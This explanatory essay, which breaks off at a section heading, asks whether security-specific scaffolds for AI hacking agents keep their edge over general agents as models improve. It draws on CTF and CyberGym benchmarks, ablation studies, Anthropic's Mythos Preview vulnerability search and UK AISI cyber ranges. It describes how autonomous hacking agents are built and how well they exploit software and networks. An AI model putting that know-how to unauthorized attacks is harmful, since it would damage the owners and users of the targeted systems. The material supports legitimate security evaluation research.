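# Whether hand-engineered scaffolds for AI hacking agents lose their advantage as models improve

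## What a scaffold is, and how its advantage can be measured

An AI hacking agent is a program in which a language model looks for weaknesses in computer systems and exploits them, choosing one action after another. The model only produces text. Other software turns that text into commands, runs them and returns the results, and people decide which tools and instructions the model gets and when a run ends. This software and these choices make up the scaffold, which many engineers call the harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines the term in much the same way. It adds that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the model and the harness together, so a score measures their combined performance.

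Security researchers have engineered scaffolds specifically for hacking, which may include scanning tools, written knowledge about kinds of vulnerability, or several copies of a model with different roles. Software companies sell general agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which put a model in a simple loop with a shell (the text interface for giving a computer commands) and other all-purpose tools. Both improve with each new generation of models, but people disagree about how the gap between them will change. Some expect general agents to overtake the engineered systems, and others expect the engineered systems to keep their lead. Still others think a scaffold now helps more by lowering cost and making results steadier than by adding successes.

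Much of the evidence comes from capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which are security exercises solved by obtaining a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) adapted the format for language models. Each task consists of an instruction, some files and a flag, and the agent uses a shell inside an isolated Linux container. The 100 tasks come from picoCTF, a competition run by Carnegie Mellon University. CTF tasks appeal to researchers because grading needs no judgement, since the submitted string either matches the flag or does not.

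### One turn of the loop

Most agents run some version of the loop set out in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At step t, the model picks the next action based on the context, c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), which records every observation o and action a so far. *ReAct* expanded the set of permitted actions from A, the actions that affect the outside world, to Â = A ∪ L, where L is language. An action from L, called a "thought", adds to the context so that later choices can build on it, but it doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation.

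Suppose a CTF task supplies a file with an image extension, and the flag is somewhere inside. The model begins its turn with reasoning, writing that the file does not open as an image, that the extension may be misleading, and that it should check the file's real type. It then acts by writing a call to a command that identifies file types. The scaffold recognises the call, runs the command in the container and appends the output to the context. This output, the observation, shows that the file is a compressed archive. On the next turn, the model reads the updated context and, if all goes well, decides to unpack the archive.

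The simplest agent in a recent CTF experiment, described in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), works this way. It has one tool for shell commands and one for Python scripts, and must give a written reason with every call. It summarises its notes when they grow too long, and stops when it outputs a flag, declares the task unsolvable, or reaches 50 iterations.

A typical failure of the loop, which Yao and colleagues already noticed, is that the model gets stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions. Researchers also dispute why the loop worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traces the loop's success on tasks such as the text game AlfWorld to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the test problems, and finds no benefit from interleaving thoughts with actions. If that is right, part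 of the procedure's apparent advantage came from knowledge that people had put in the prompt. It is similarly unclear how much of an engineered hacking scaffold's advantage comes from its procedure and how much from knowledge people built into it.

### The parts of a scaffold

Researchers break scaffolds down in different ways. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 coding agents and described them along 12 dimensions. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) uses five components (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection) and covers all 32 combinations. For hacking agents, it helps to separate security expertise from features that would help any agent, which gives five different components: tools and environment, control flow, security knowledge in prompts, budget and repeated attempts, and checking of results.

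Tools and environment are what the model can use. Rombaut counted between 0 and 37 tools that the model could call, but this number is a poor guide to what it can use, because a single shell gives it access to every program in the container. Much therefore depends on what was installed there beforehand.

Control flow determines who decides the next step and what information each call to the model includes, so it covers memory too. Security knowledge in prompts ranges from a line assigning the role of a CTF expert to long descriptions of vulnerability classes and how to test for them. Even the simplest agent of Bouchari and colleagues has the role line.

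A budget may limit steps, tokens (the units of text for which providers charge), money or time. It also covers how many times the agent may start over. Performance over repeated attempts is usually measured by pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. Anthropic contrasts it with pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. The two measures diverge quickly as k grows. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on every task has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%.

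A scaffold can check an action before it runs or a result afterwards. Bouchari and colleagues built an Evaluator, a second model call that scores the reason for each command and can block the command up to three times. An outside check on the answer may help more. Yang and colleagues tested different procedures with GPT-3.5 Turbo on 200 ordinary shell tasks (not CTFs). ReAct solved 20.5%, a plan-first procedure 28.0%, and a plain "try again" loop 46.5%. The loop ran until the environment confirmed success or ten turns had passed, whereas the other agents had to judge for themselves when they had finished. This difference is an obvious possible explanation for the loop's higher score, but the experiment does not isolate it. On database tasks, ReAct did better than the loop, with 58.7% against 47.3%, even though it still had to judge for itself when it had finished.

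Adding components to a scaffold does not always improve the agent. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added components one at a time to a minimal coding agent and tested each on ProgramBench, where the agent must write a whole program from scratch. With the model Qwen3.7-Max, helper agents for task-specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised the score by 5.91 points, while helpers with generic software roles lowered it. Compressing the agent's memory lowered the score by 4.86 points, apparently because the summaries dropped details the agent needed later.

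Whole designs fall on a scale of how much people decide before the run starts. A bare shell loop is at the low end. It gives the model a command line and leaves every other choice to the model. A coding agent such as Claude Code comes next. It offers tools for reading and editing files and can start helper agents, but the model decides whether to use them, and in the CTF experiment it rarely started helpers. A planner with specialist roles is further along. In the most elaborate design of Bouchari and colleagues, a reconnaissance step explores the target, a Planner classifies the vulnerability and writes an attack plan, an Executor carries it out, and the Evaluator compares each action with the plan. People fixed the roles and their order, but the model still picks the individual commands. A fixed workflow is at the high end, with the model filling in stages that it cannot rearrange.

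Anthropic's *Building effective agents* places the main division on this scale between workflows, which follow "predefined code paths", and agents, in which the model directs its own process. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) use a similar distinction in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* when they urge security researchers to move from workflow-based agents to trained ones. The distinction is less clear in real systems; 11 of the 13 coding agents that Rombaut examined combine several kinds of loop.

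The scale does not measure how much engineering went into a scaffold. Claude Code is heavily engineered, but none of that engineering is specific to hacking. This distinction matters when reading the larger literature on software tasks, where studies typically compare thin and thick general scaffolds. Hu and colleagues, for example, compare mini-SWE-agent, which offers little beyond a command line, with OpenCode, a full product. Their results help show whether scaffolding in general loses value, but bear only indirectly on whether security expertise does.

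### Sutton's bitter lesson and its extension to scaffolds

People who expect engineered scaffolds to lose their advantage often draw on *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation win in the end, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if the amount of computation were fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. Somewhat later, far more computation becomes available, and general methods that use it overtake the systems built on human knowledge.

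In chess, the best-known case, most researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with search plus learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton sees the same pattern in each case. Researchers build in what they know, which always helps in the short term but later plateaus and even holds back progress. The breakthrough comes from scaling up computation through search and learning, the two methods that, in the essay's words, "seem to scale arbitrarily".

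Sutton's essay does not discuss scaffolds around trained language models, and applying it to them takes extra assumptions. Sutton argues against building knowledge into the system that searches or learns. A scaffold is outside a model that has already been trained, so his argument applies only if the next model learns what the scaffold now supplies. That is plausible for written knowledge about vulnerabilities but less plausible for a working scanner, although a model with a shell and a network connection might install one itself. Others have added the claim that a scaffold loses its value with the next model or two. Sutton gives no rate, and the lesson took decades to learn in Go.

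Sutton's argument is harder to extend to scaffolds because some parts of a scaffold use the kind of methods he says win out. A system that launches a hundred attempts and keeps whichever one passes a check uses computation for search, much as the chess programs did. His argument therefore applies to security knowledge in prompts and a fixed order of steps, but hardly to budget and checking. Where it does apply, it implies that the engineered scaffold should eventually become worse than the general agent, not just lose some of its lead, because the built-in knowledge holds back progress.

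Traversal's *The Bitter Lesson for Agent Harnesses*, a blog post from a company that sells agents for investigating software outages, is an example of the extension in practice. It argues against using a router that sends a problem to a specialist, a separate summariser or a fixed sequence of steps. It argues that each locks in a human guess before any evidence has come in. The post contains no measurements. It also keeps a place for human expertise, as written procedures that the model can choose to load, so its objection is to people controlling the order of work.

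The opposite case, that scaffolds keep their advantage, rests on how agents recover from mistakes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a better model runs into fewer errors, but that the response to an error depends on the scaffold and "does not improve when the model is upgraded". This seems too strong as a general claim, because a model can also respond to an error itself, by rereading its output and trying another command. The paper does show that a strong model can still benefit. Changing only the scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. But a result from one model can't show whether the benefit shrinks as models improve, since the same changes might have helped a weaker model twice as much, or half as much.

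### Advantage, erosion and catch-up

The scaffold advantage is the result with the engineered scaffold minus the result with the general agent, using the same model, tasks and budget. Measuring a trend in this advantage requires at least two models and two scaffolds. Erosion is a fall in the advantage from one model generation to the next. Catch-up occurs when a newer model in a general agent matches an older model in an engineered scaffold. The numbers in this table are invented.

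| | General agent | Engineered scaffold | Scaffold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Newer model | 80% | 90% | 10 points |

The table shows catch-up, because the newer model scores 80% in the general agent and the older model scores only 50% in the engineered scaffold. This does not prove that the scaffold has become pointless. If the newer model had scored 60% in the general agent and 80% in the engineered scaffold, catch-up would still have occurred, but the scaffold's advantage would have stayed at 20 points. Any large enough improvement in models will produce catch-up, which compares two cells that differ in both model and scaffold, while measuring erosion requires all four cells.

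Zhang and colleagues describe the two designs that researchers can choose between. A locked-harness protocol runs every model in one scaffold and so fills a single column. A factorial protocol crosses models with scaffolds and can reveal an interaction, meaning that the effect of the scaffold depends on the model. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, compute the interaction for each pair as its score, minus the model's average, minus the harness's average, plus the overall average. For the older model in the general agent that is 30 − 40 − 55 + 62.5 = −2.5. The other three cells come to 2.5 or −2.5 as well, and the 10 points of erosion are four times that figure. (The same four scores can also serve to divide credit between the people who build scaffolds and the models.)

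Keeping the model, tasks and budget the same is difficult. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ask evaluators to declare first what they are comparing and then to match everything else, including retry rules and spending limits. When evaluators compare scaffolds, the prompts and memory may differ, but the model may not. In the CTF experiment, Claude Code and the researchers' own best designs all solved 19 of 30 tasks, but under different conditions. Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.5 with one attempt per task, while the others ran on GPT-5 and got credit for any success in three attempts. The tie is therefore between complete systems, and it does not show that the scaffold advantage is zero.

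Outside security, experiments that pair different models with different scaffolds show the scaffold's advantage shrinking as models improve on some tasks but not on others. Hu and colleagues found that OpenCode's lead over the minimal agent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing reported software faults, shrank from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 with the much stronger Qwen3.7-Max. On ProgramBench, only the newest models gained consistently from OpenCode. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained recent models specifically on fault repair, which would make a scaffold less necessary for that task. Starace's *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested a preregistered prediction that better models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder level of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the most capable model gained the most from the scaffold.

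### How the choice of measure can decide the answer

In the invented table, the scaffold's advantage halves, from 20 percentage points with the older model to 10 with the newer one. The advantage barely changes if it is measured in odds, which are successes divided by failures. Moving from the general agent to the engineered scaffold raises the older model's odds from 30/70, or 0.43, to 50/50, or 1, a factor of 2.33. It raises the newer model's odds from 80/20, or 4, to 90/10, or 9, a factor of 2.25. The advantage grows if it is measured as the share of the general agent's failures that the scaffold removes. The older model fails 70 tasks in 100 with the general agent, and the scaffold gives a net reduction of 20, or 29%. The newer model fails 20, and the net reduction is 10, or 50%.

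From the same four numbers, one can correctly conclude that the advantage halved, held steady or grew by three quarters, depending on the measure. Someone deciding whether a scaffold is worth building for a given set of targets should look at percentage points, because 10 extra successes in 100 are worth half as much as 20. The odds ratio is suited to judging whether the scaffold gives a strong model the same push as a weak one, because it accounts for the fact that an equal push moves scores less near 100%. A defender who has to find every vulnerability will care most about the failures that remain.

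The advantage in percentage points is also limited, on real benchmarks too, because scores can't exceed 100%. Once the general agent scores 80%, even a perfect scaffold can add only 20 points. A fall in the point advantage near the top of the range is therefore weak evidence that the scaffold contributes less, unless another measure falls with it.

A scaffold's gain in points and the share of failures it removes sometimes fall together. Hu and colleagues list gains over the minimal agent on SWE-bench Verified, another fault-repair test. For the scaffold OpenHands, the gain fell from 13.60 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.47 with Claude 4 Sonnet, and the share of failures removed fell from 29% to 16%. The results for an entry labelled "Tools" are less clear. Between the same two models, its gain fell from 10.40 to 7.47 points, which suggests erosion, but the share of failures removed barely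 changed, from 22% to 21%. Both measures were lower with the stronger Claude 4 Opus, at 5.60 points and 17%.

A scaffold's measured advantage also depends on how success is defined. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao and colleagues tested ten models with seven harnesses on office and software jobs, each with several separately graded parts. Models with higher average scores varied less from harness to harness, with a rank correlation of −0.76. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, which varied little, but the share of jobs it completed in full still differed by 9 points between harnesses.

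Repeated attempts can have the same effect on CTF tasks. Bouchari and colleagues tested GPT-5 with a single Executor and with a more elaborate design that had a Planner and an Evaluator. Both solved 19 of 30 tasks at least once in three attempts, so the elaborate design had no advantage at pass@3. It succeeded in 53 of 90 individual runs, compared with 45 for the Executor, a lead of 9 percentage points. It solved 16 tasks on all three attempts, while the Executor solved 12. That is a lead of 13 percentage points, but the task set is so small that this amounts to only four tasks.

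## The case that general agents overtake engineered ones

People who expect general agents to win start from how engineers build scaffolds. An engineer watches a model fail at something and adds a tool, a prompt or an extra step that gets it past the failure. When the next model no longer fails there, the addition has nothing left to do and may get in the way. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. An engineered scaffold adds successes mainly by compensating for weaknesses in the model.
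2. Training removes those weaknesses from later models.
3. A procedure that people fixed for a weaker model stops a stronger one from choosing a better procedure.
4. So the scaffold advantage shrinks with each generation and eventually becomes negative.

The argument needs the premise about fixed procedures to reach the same conclusion as Sutton. Without it, the argument would show only that general agents catch up with engineered ones, because a tool that a model no longer needs does no harm if the model can ignore it.

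### How scaffold features become unnecessary

EnIGMA, a hacking agent that Abramovich and colleagues presented in September 2024, illustrates compensation. Its main new feature was a set of Interactive Agent Tools, which let a model keep a session open with a program such as a debugger. A simple loop handles such programs badly because it waits for each command to finish, while a debugger keeps running and waits for its next instruction. Three months later, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov et al., 2024) showed that a model could do well without these tools. Its team, at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, banned interactive programs and text editors. GPT-4o managed with basic shell commands and Python, and the agent scored higher than EnIGMA on the same benchmark.

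Two systems that let a model look inside a running program illustrate the effect of training. In *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*, the security company depthfirst reports giving its agent a way to insert debugging statements into a program and recompile it. The agent rarely used the option and mostly kept guessing at inputs. When depthfirst added a second agent solely to insert those statements, the success rate rose from about 41% to 48%. Anthropic's researchers needed no such helper when they tested a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In a typical attempt described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the model runs the program to check its hypotheses and decides when to add debugging code or use a debugger.

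The two teams gave their models different tasks, so this comparison is illustrative, not controlled. It also shows that training can't replace the environment a model works in. Mythos Preview no longer needed anyone to push it towards debugging, but people still had to provide a container in which it could run and change the program.

Another objection to the premise about training is that a new model might not learn what a particular scaffold supplies. Carlini and colleagues partly answer this by writing that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these hacking abilities, which came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, developers can make a security scaffold unnecessary without trying to.

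The agent that came with InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 picoCTF tasks, shows how a scaffold can restrict a model. It allowed ten actions per task, showed the model only its last five actions and their results, and cut each result to 500 characters. Turtayev and colleagues saw in their logs that the model had often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. They gave the model the full history, 3,500 characters per result and eventually 30 turns.

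They also tried Tree of Thoughts, a more elaborate procedure in which the model proposed five actions at each turn, the scaffold tried each one in a reset environment, and an evaluator kept the two most promising. It did no better than their simpler agent, and worse than letting that agent start over several times. Neither example fully supports the premise, because the tight limits on turns and memory contained no security expertise, and Tree of Thoughts is a general search method that failed to help. Direct evidence would be a security workflow that once raised scores but now makes a stronger model do worse than it would in a plain loop.

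### InterCode-CTF, from 40% to 95%

The history of InterCode-CTF is the strongest example for this argument. In 2023 Yang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks in their simple loop. In March 2024 Google DeepMind researchers evaluating models for dangerous capabilities reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 tasks they kept, or 29%. EnIGMA then solved 72 of 100, which its developers credited to their new interactive tools. A specialised scaffold now held the record by a wide margin, and anyone extrapolating would have expected more specialised engineering to set the next one.

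Turtayev and colleagues solved 81 of 85 tasks, or 95%, in December 2024. Their best agent ran GPT-4o in a ReAct loop and had five attempts at each task, with up to 30 turns per attempt. Once per attempt, before the twelfth turn, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview reviewed the attempt so far and wrote a plan.

The team then ran an ablation study, changing one part of this agent at a time.

| Change to the full agent | Tasks solved out of 85 |
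|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No plan | 78 |
| No additional software packages | 78 |
| Commands stop after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| InterCode's original way of reading commands | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini replaces GPT-4o | 71 |

Using a weaker model caused the biggest loss, as expected if the argument is right. The next biggest came from changing how the scaffold read the model's commands. InterCode's loop had to pick the command out of free text, while the new agent used a GPT-4o feature called structured output, which makes the model reply in a fixed format. The company that supplies the model had in effect taken over some of the scaffold's work. With each of the remaining changes, the agent solved two to four fewer tasks. Those differences may be partly luck, since Turtayev and colleagues had seen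 agents solve a task in one run and fail it in another with identical settings.

The study also contains a comparison that fits the argument less well. In InterCode's original loop, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 in ten. In the new agent without the planning step, it solved 78 in five attempts. Since the model was the same and had fewer attempts, the 35 additional tasks came from the scaffold and its environment. Turtayev and colleagues conclude that earlier studies had failed to draw out what models could already do. The 95% is therefore evidence about the kind of scaffold that helps, because general features were enough to reach it without EnIGMA's special tools. It provides little evidence about model generations, since the two papers appeared only about three months apart.

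The size of the plain agent's lead over EnIGMA is also uncertain, because the two were scored on different sets of tasks. EnIGMA's 72 successes are out of 100 tasks, but Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 of these when they tested the plain agent. Twelve needed internet resources that were unavailable, two needed a model that could see images, and one had a flag that no longer matched its website. EnIGMA solved between 57 and 72 of the remaining 85, depending on how many of the excluded tasks it solved. The plain agent solved 81, so its lead on the shared tasks was between 9 and 24 tasks, or roughly 11 to 28 percentage points. The gap between the headline figures, 95% and 72%, is 23 points.

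Extra attempts might account for much of that lead. In the original loop, going from one attempt to ten let GPT-4 solve 13 more tasks and GPT-4o 17 more. In the paper's comparison of the four systems, only the plain agent's score is labeled as using multiple attempts. The comparison also doesn't state which model each system used, even though o1-preview solved 49 tasks and GPT-4o solved 26 with one attempt in the original loop.

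The plain agent was also partly engineered. It ran on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools. The team watched which programs the model tried to use and installed them in advance, and they added RsaCtfTool, a common tool for cryptography tasks in CTF competitions. Under a strict definition, this makes the agent an engineered scaffold with a general loop. The ablation suggests that the additional packages contributed little, because the agent still solved 78 tasks without them.

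Finally, the models may have seen some answers during training. After an agent running GPT-3.5 Turbo got stuck on one task and submitted flags that belonged to others, Turtayev and colleagues asked an agent to submit flags without solving anything. It got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two turns, which they interpret as a sign that the flags were easy to guess. In another case, the agent worked on one task using a web address from a different one. They conclude that the training data probably included part of the benchmark. Such contamination would mostly distort comparisons between models, such as GPT-4's lead over Gemini 1.0. It would matter less when comparing scaffolds that run the same model, because both would benefit.

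### Catch-up on CyberGym

CyberGym is a harder and more realistic test. Each of its roughly 1,500 tasks is based on a real vulnerability in a large open-source project. The agent gets the source code and a description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw and crashes the program. When the benchmark was released, the best system succeeded about 20% of the time. Anthropic later reported about 28% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and attributed the improvement over earlier results to better scaffolding. depthfirst's system reached about 53%.

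The company reports how much each step added on a development set of 50 tasks. Its baseline agent scored about 22% with Sonnet 4.5 and 30% with GPT-5, so switching models added 8 points. A few sentences of explanation in the prompt added another 8. The agent had been producing plausible inputs, seeing no crash, and concluding that the testing setup must be broken. It kept trying once the prompt explained that the setup worked and would register a crash if the input was right. Permission to edit and recompile the program raised the score to 41%, and the agent dedicated to debugging statements raised it to 48%. Small helper agents, which took on narrow jobs and kept details out of the main agent's context, raised it to about 51%. Each task is worth 2 points, so some of these gains amount to only a task or two. The final 53% is from a separate set of about 1,320 tasks.

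depthfirst had finished this evaluation when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and reported 50% on CyberGym. On one reading, a new model had wiped out a year of security engineering. The results fit into the same kind of table as the invented scores used earlier to define erosion.

| | Simpler agent | depthfirst's system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30% | about 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% | no result |

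Opus 4.5 in a simpler agent scored 50%, within 3 points of the older model in depthfirst's engineered system. Whether the scaffold's advantage shrank with the newer model depends on how Opus 4.5 would score in depthfirst's system. A score of 73% would keep the advantage at 23 points, 55% would mean that most of it had gone, and anything under 50% would mean that the general agent had overtaken the engineered one. depthfirst is optimistic that the scaffold would still help, writing that improvements in models and in agent design are "additive rather than competing", but it published no run with Opus 4.5 to support this prediction.

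The three filled cells are not strictly comparable either. The 30% comes from the small development set, and depthfirst used only the part of CyberGym with the more consistent testing setup. The company warns that its result isn't "one-to-one comparable" with those of more generic agents. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 also come from different developers, so they differ in model family as well as generation. The agent behind Anthropic's 50% may also have included some engineering, as the one behind its earlier 28% did.

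Another problem with repeating the experiment on today's models is that CyberGym scores are getting closer to the maximum. A forum post, *Claude Mythos Preview*, lists scores of 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview.

### Anthropic's scaffold for Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The scaffold behind this work is simple, as Carlini and colleagues say. They put a program and its source code in a container without internet access, then run Claude Code with Mythos Preview inside it, using a prompt that essentially tells the model to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the code, identifies a possible vulnerability, runs the program to test it, and repeats this as many times as needed. It then reports either that it found no bug or that it found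 one, with a working demonstration.

The researchers placed a short fixed sequence of steps around this free-running agent. First, the model ranks every file in the project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that handles raw data from the internet or checks users' identities might get a 5. The researchers then start many separate agents, beginning with the highest-ranked files, and give each agent a different file to focus on so that they don't find the same bug hundreds of times. Lastly, a fresh copy of Mythos Preview judges whether each reported bug is real and interesting, which filters out flaws that are technically valid but would rarely matter. Human experts check the most severe findings before Anthropic reports them to the software's maintainers.

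The workflow contains almost no instructions about how to hack. People decided how to divide up the search and filter its results, but left the security judgements to the model, including which files looked dangerous. Most of the workflow serves to manage a large number of attempts. Carlini and colleagues ran the scaffold about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, at a total cost under $20,000, and found several dozen flaws. One was a 27-year-old bug that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. Spending on search is compatible with Sutton's lesson, so this result does little to weaken the view that engineered scaffolds will lose their advantage.

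The Firefox experiment gives an idea of how much the model itself had improved. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn vulnerabilities it had found in the browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more cases. The target was a test program that imitates part of Firefox without the sandbox and other outer defences, so these weren't successful attacks on a complete browser. Epoch AI, an outside research group that combined the results of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, also judged Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development.

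A jump from 2 to 181 makes it very likely that general agents catch up, since an engineered scaffold would have had to improve Opus 4.6 enormously to keep up. In one case Carlini and colleagues mention, an independent company showed that Opus 4.6 could exploit a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only with human guidance. Mythos Preview found and exploited the same flaw after only the initial request, so training had replaced the guidance for that task.

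The Firefox experiment did not include a security-specific scaffold, so its bug counts can't show whether one would still have helped Mythos Preview. Anthropic found serious bugs with a simple setup, which proves that such a scaffold isn't necessary for finding them. A scaffold could still find more bugs or reduce wasted effort. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare had an experience contrary to Anthropic's with the same model.

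### The AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

Finding a flaw in one program is only part of breaking into a network. So the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must work through from an initial foothold to a final objective. In a 2026 paper on multi-step attacks, Folkerts and colleagues described one called The Last Ones. The agent must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected company database, which takes a human professional about 20 hours.

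The agent in that paper was a general loop. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses the data, describes it as a standard ReAct-style agent with access to Kali Linux and some additional cyber-specific tools. It could use up to 100 million tokens per run and compressed its context when it grew too long. So AISI put its security engineering into the agent's tools and let the model choose the order of the attack steps.

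Scores on The Last Ones rose quickly. According to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10.

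These ranges were fairly easy. The Last Ones was weakly defended, and its designers had planted a route for the agent to find. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

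*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest description of the setup. The models started on a Kali Linux machine with network access but no login credentials, and received their objective "and nothing else". Zorz does not name the agent loop, so it is unclear whether AISI used the same one as for The Last Ones, but the loop did not come with a plan of attack. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in any earlier range.

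This is the best available support for the premise that fixed procedures restrict strong models. A workflow is easy to write when its author knows roughly how the attack will go, but nobody had laid out a way into Zero Energy, so an author would have had to guess. The Astra models could change course after an experiment, which a model confined to that guess could not have done. The support is only indirect, because AISI did not report a run in which a fixed workflow held an Astra model back.

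Several conditions make Zero Energy a weaker guide to real attacks. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the range had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. A mistake in the network's configuration also let the models reach internal systems more easily than AISI intended. These conditions matter less for comparing the three models, if all of them faced the same network.

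GPT-6.2 Astra scored 12 out of 12 on the Zero Energy range, so an engineered scaffold's advantage there is zero at best. GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes, which left it the most room to improve. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) relays AISI's view that the older model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. If someone built a scaffold in which it solved the range even occasionally, the scaffold advantage would have fallen between the two models, though partly because GPT-6.2 Astra's score can't exceed 100%. Zorz notes that AISI still lists better scaffolding, along with bigger budgets and human steering, among the things that could improve results.

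### General agents are engineered products too

One objection is that Claude Code, which ran the search for vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, is itself heavily engineered, so when it beats a security company's system, one elaborate product has beaten another. The consultancy Booz Allen similarly argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that the real unit of cyber risk is increasingly the full system of model, harness, tools and autonomy.

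This objection is correct, but it mostly narrows the argument. People who expect general agents to win can limit their claim to security-specific engineering, which Claude Code lacks, but they would have to give up the stronger claim that scaffolds in general are losing their value. Palisade's experiments are already evidence against that stronger claim, since a better general loop nearly doubled what GPT-4o could solve, even when the old loop got twice as many attempts.

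A more troubling version of the objection is that Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell both models and general agents, may train their models to work with those agents in particular. A model trained with Claude Code's tools would use them better than it would use a security company's unfamiliar tools. An experiment could then hold the model, the tasks and the budget constant and still favour the general agent. That agent might win because the model was trained with it, even if the specialised design would be better for a model trained with both.

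One way to check whether a model's results depend on its developer's agent is to run the model outside it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from two outside benchmarks. ExploitGym runs each model in the harness its developer recommends, so Claude models run in Claude Code. With two hours per task, Mythos Preview exploited the intended vulnerability in 157 of 898 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15. ExploitBench uses the same harness for every model. Its tasks come from 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the highest level of success is running arbitrary code inside the engine. Mythos Preview reached that level on 21 of the flaws, and no other model reached it on any in the same harness.

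Mythos Preview therefore kept a very large lead without Claude Code, so the lead is hard to attribute to familiarity with one product. ExploitBench's scoreboard also provides rare direct evidence of what a specialised scaffold can add. One other model reached the highest level, on 2 of the 41 flaws, but only with a proprietary scaffold. The scaffold made a real difference to that model, though much less than switching to Mythos Preview did. Finding out whether the two gains add up would require running Mythos Preview in the proprietary scaffold.

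Familiarity may favour general agents now, but that could change. depthfirst says it is optimising models as well as the systems around them. A security company that trains a model to use its own specialised tools could gain the same advantage that Anthropic may have with Claude Code. Training would then strengthen an engineered scaffold instead of making it unnecessary.

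## The case that engineered systems keep their advantage

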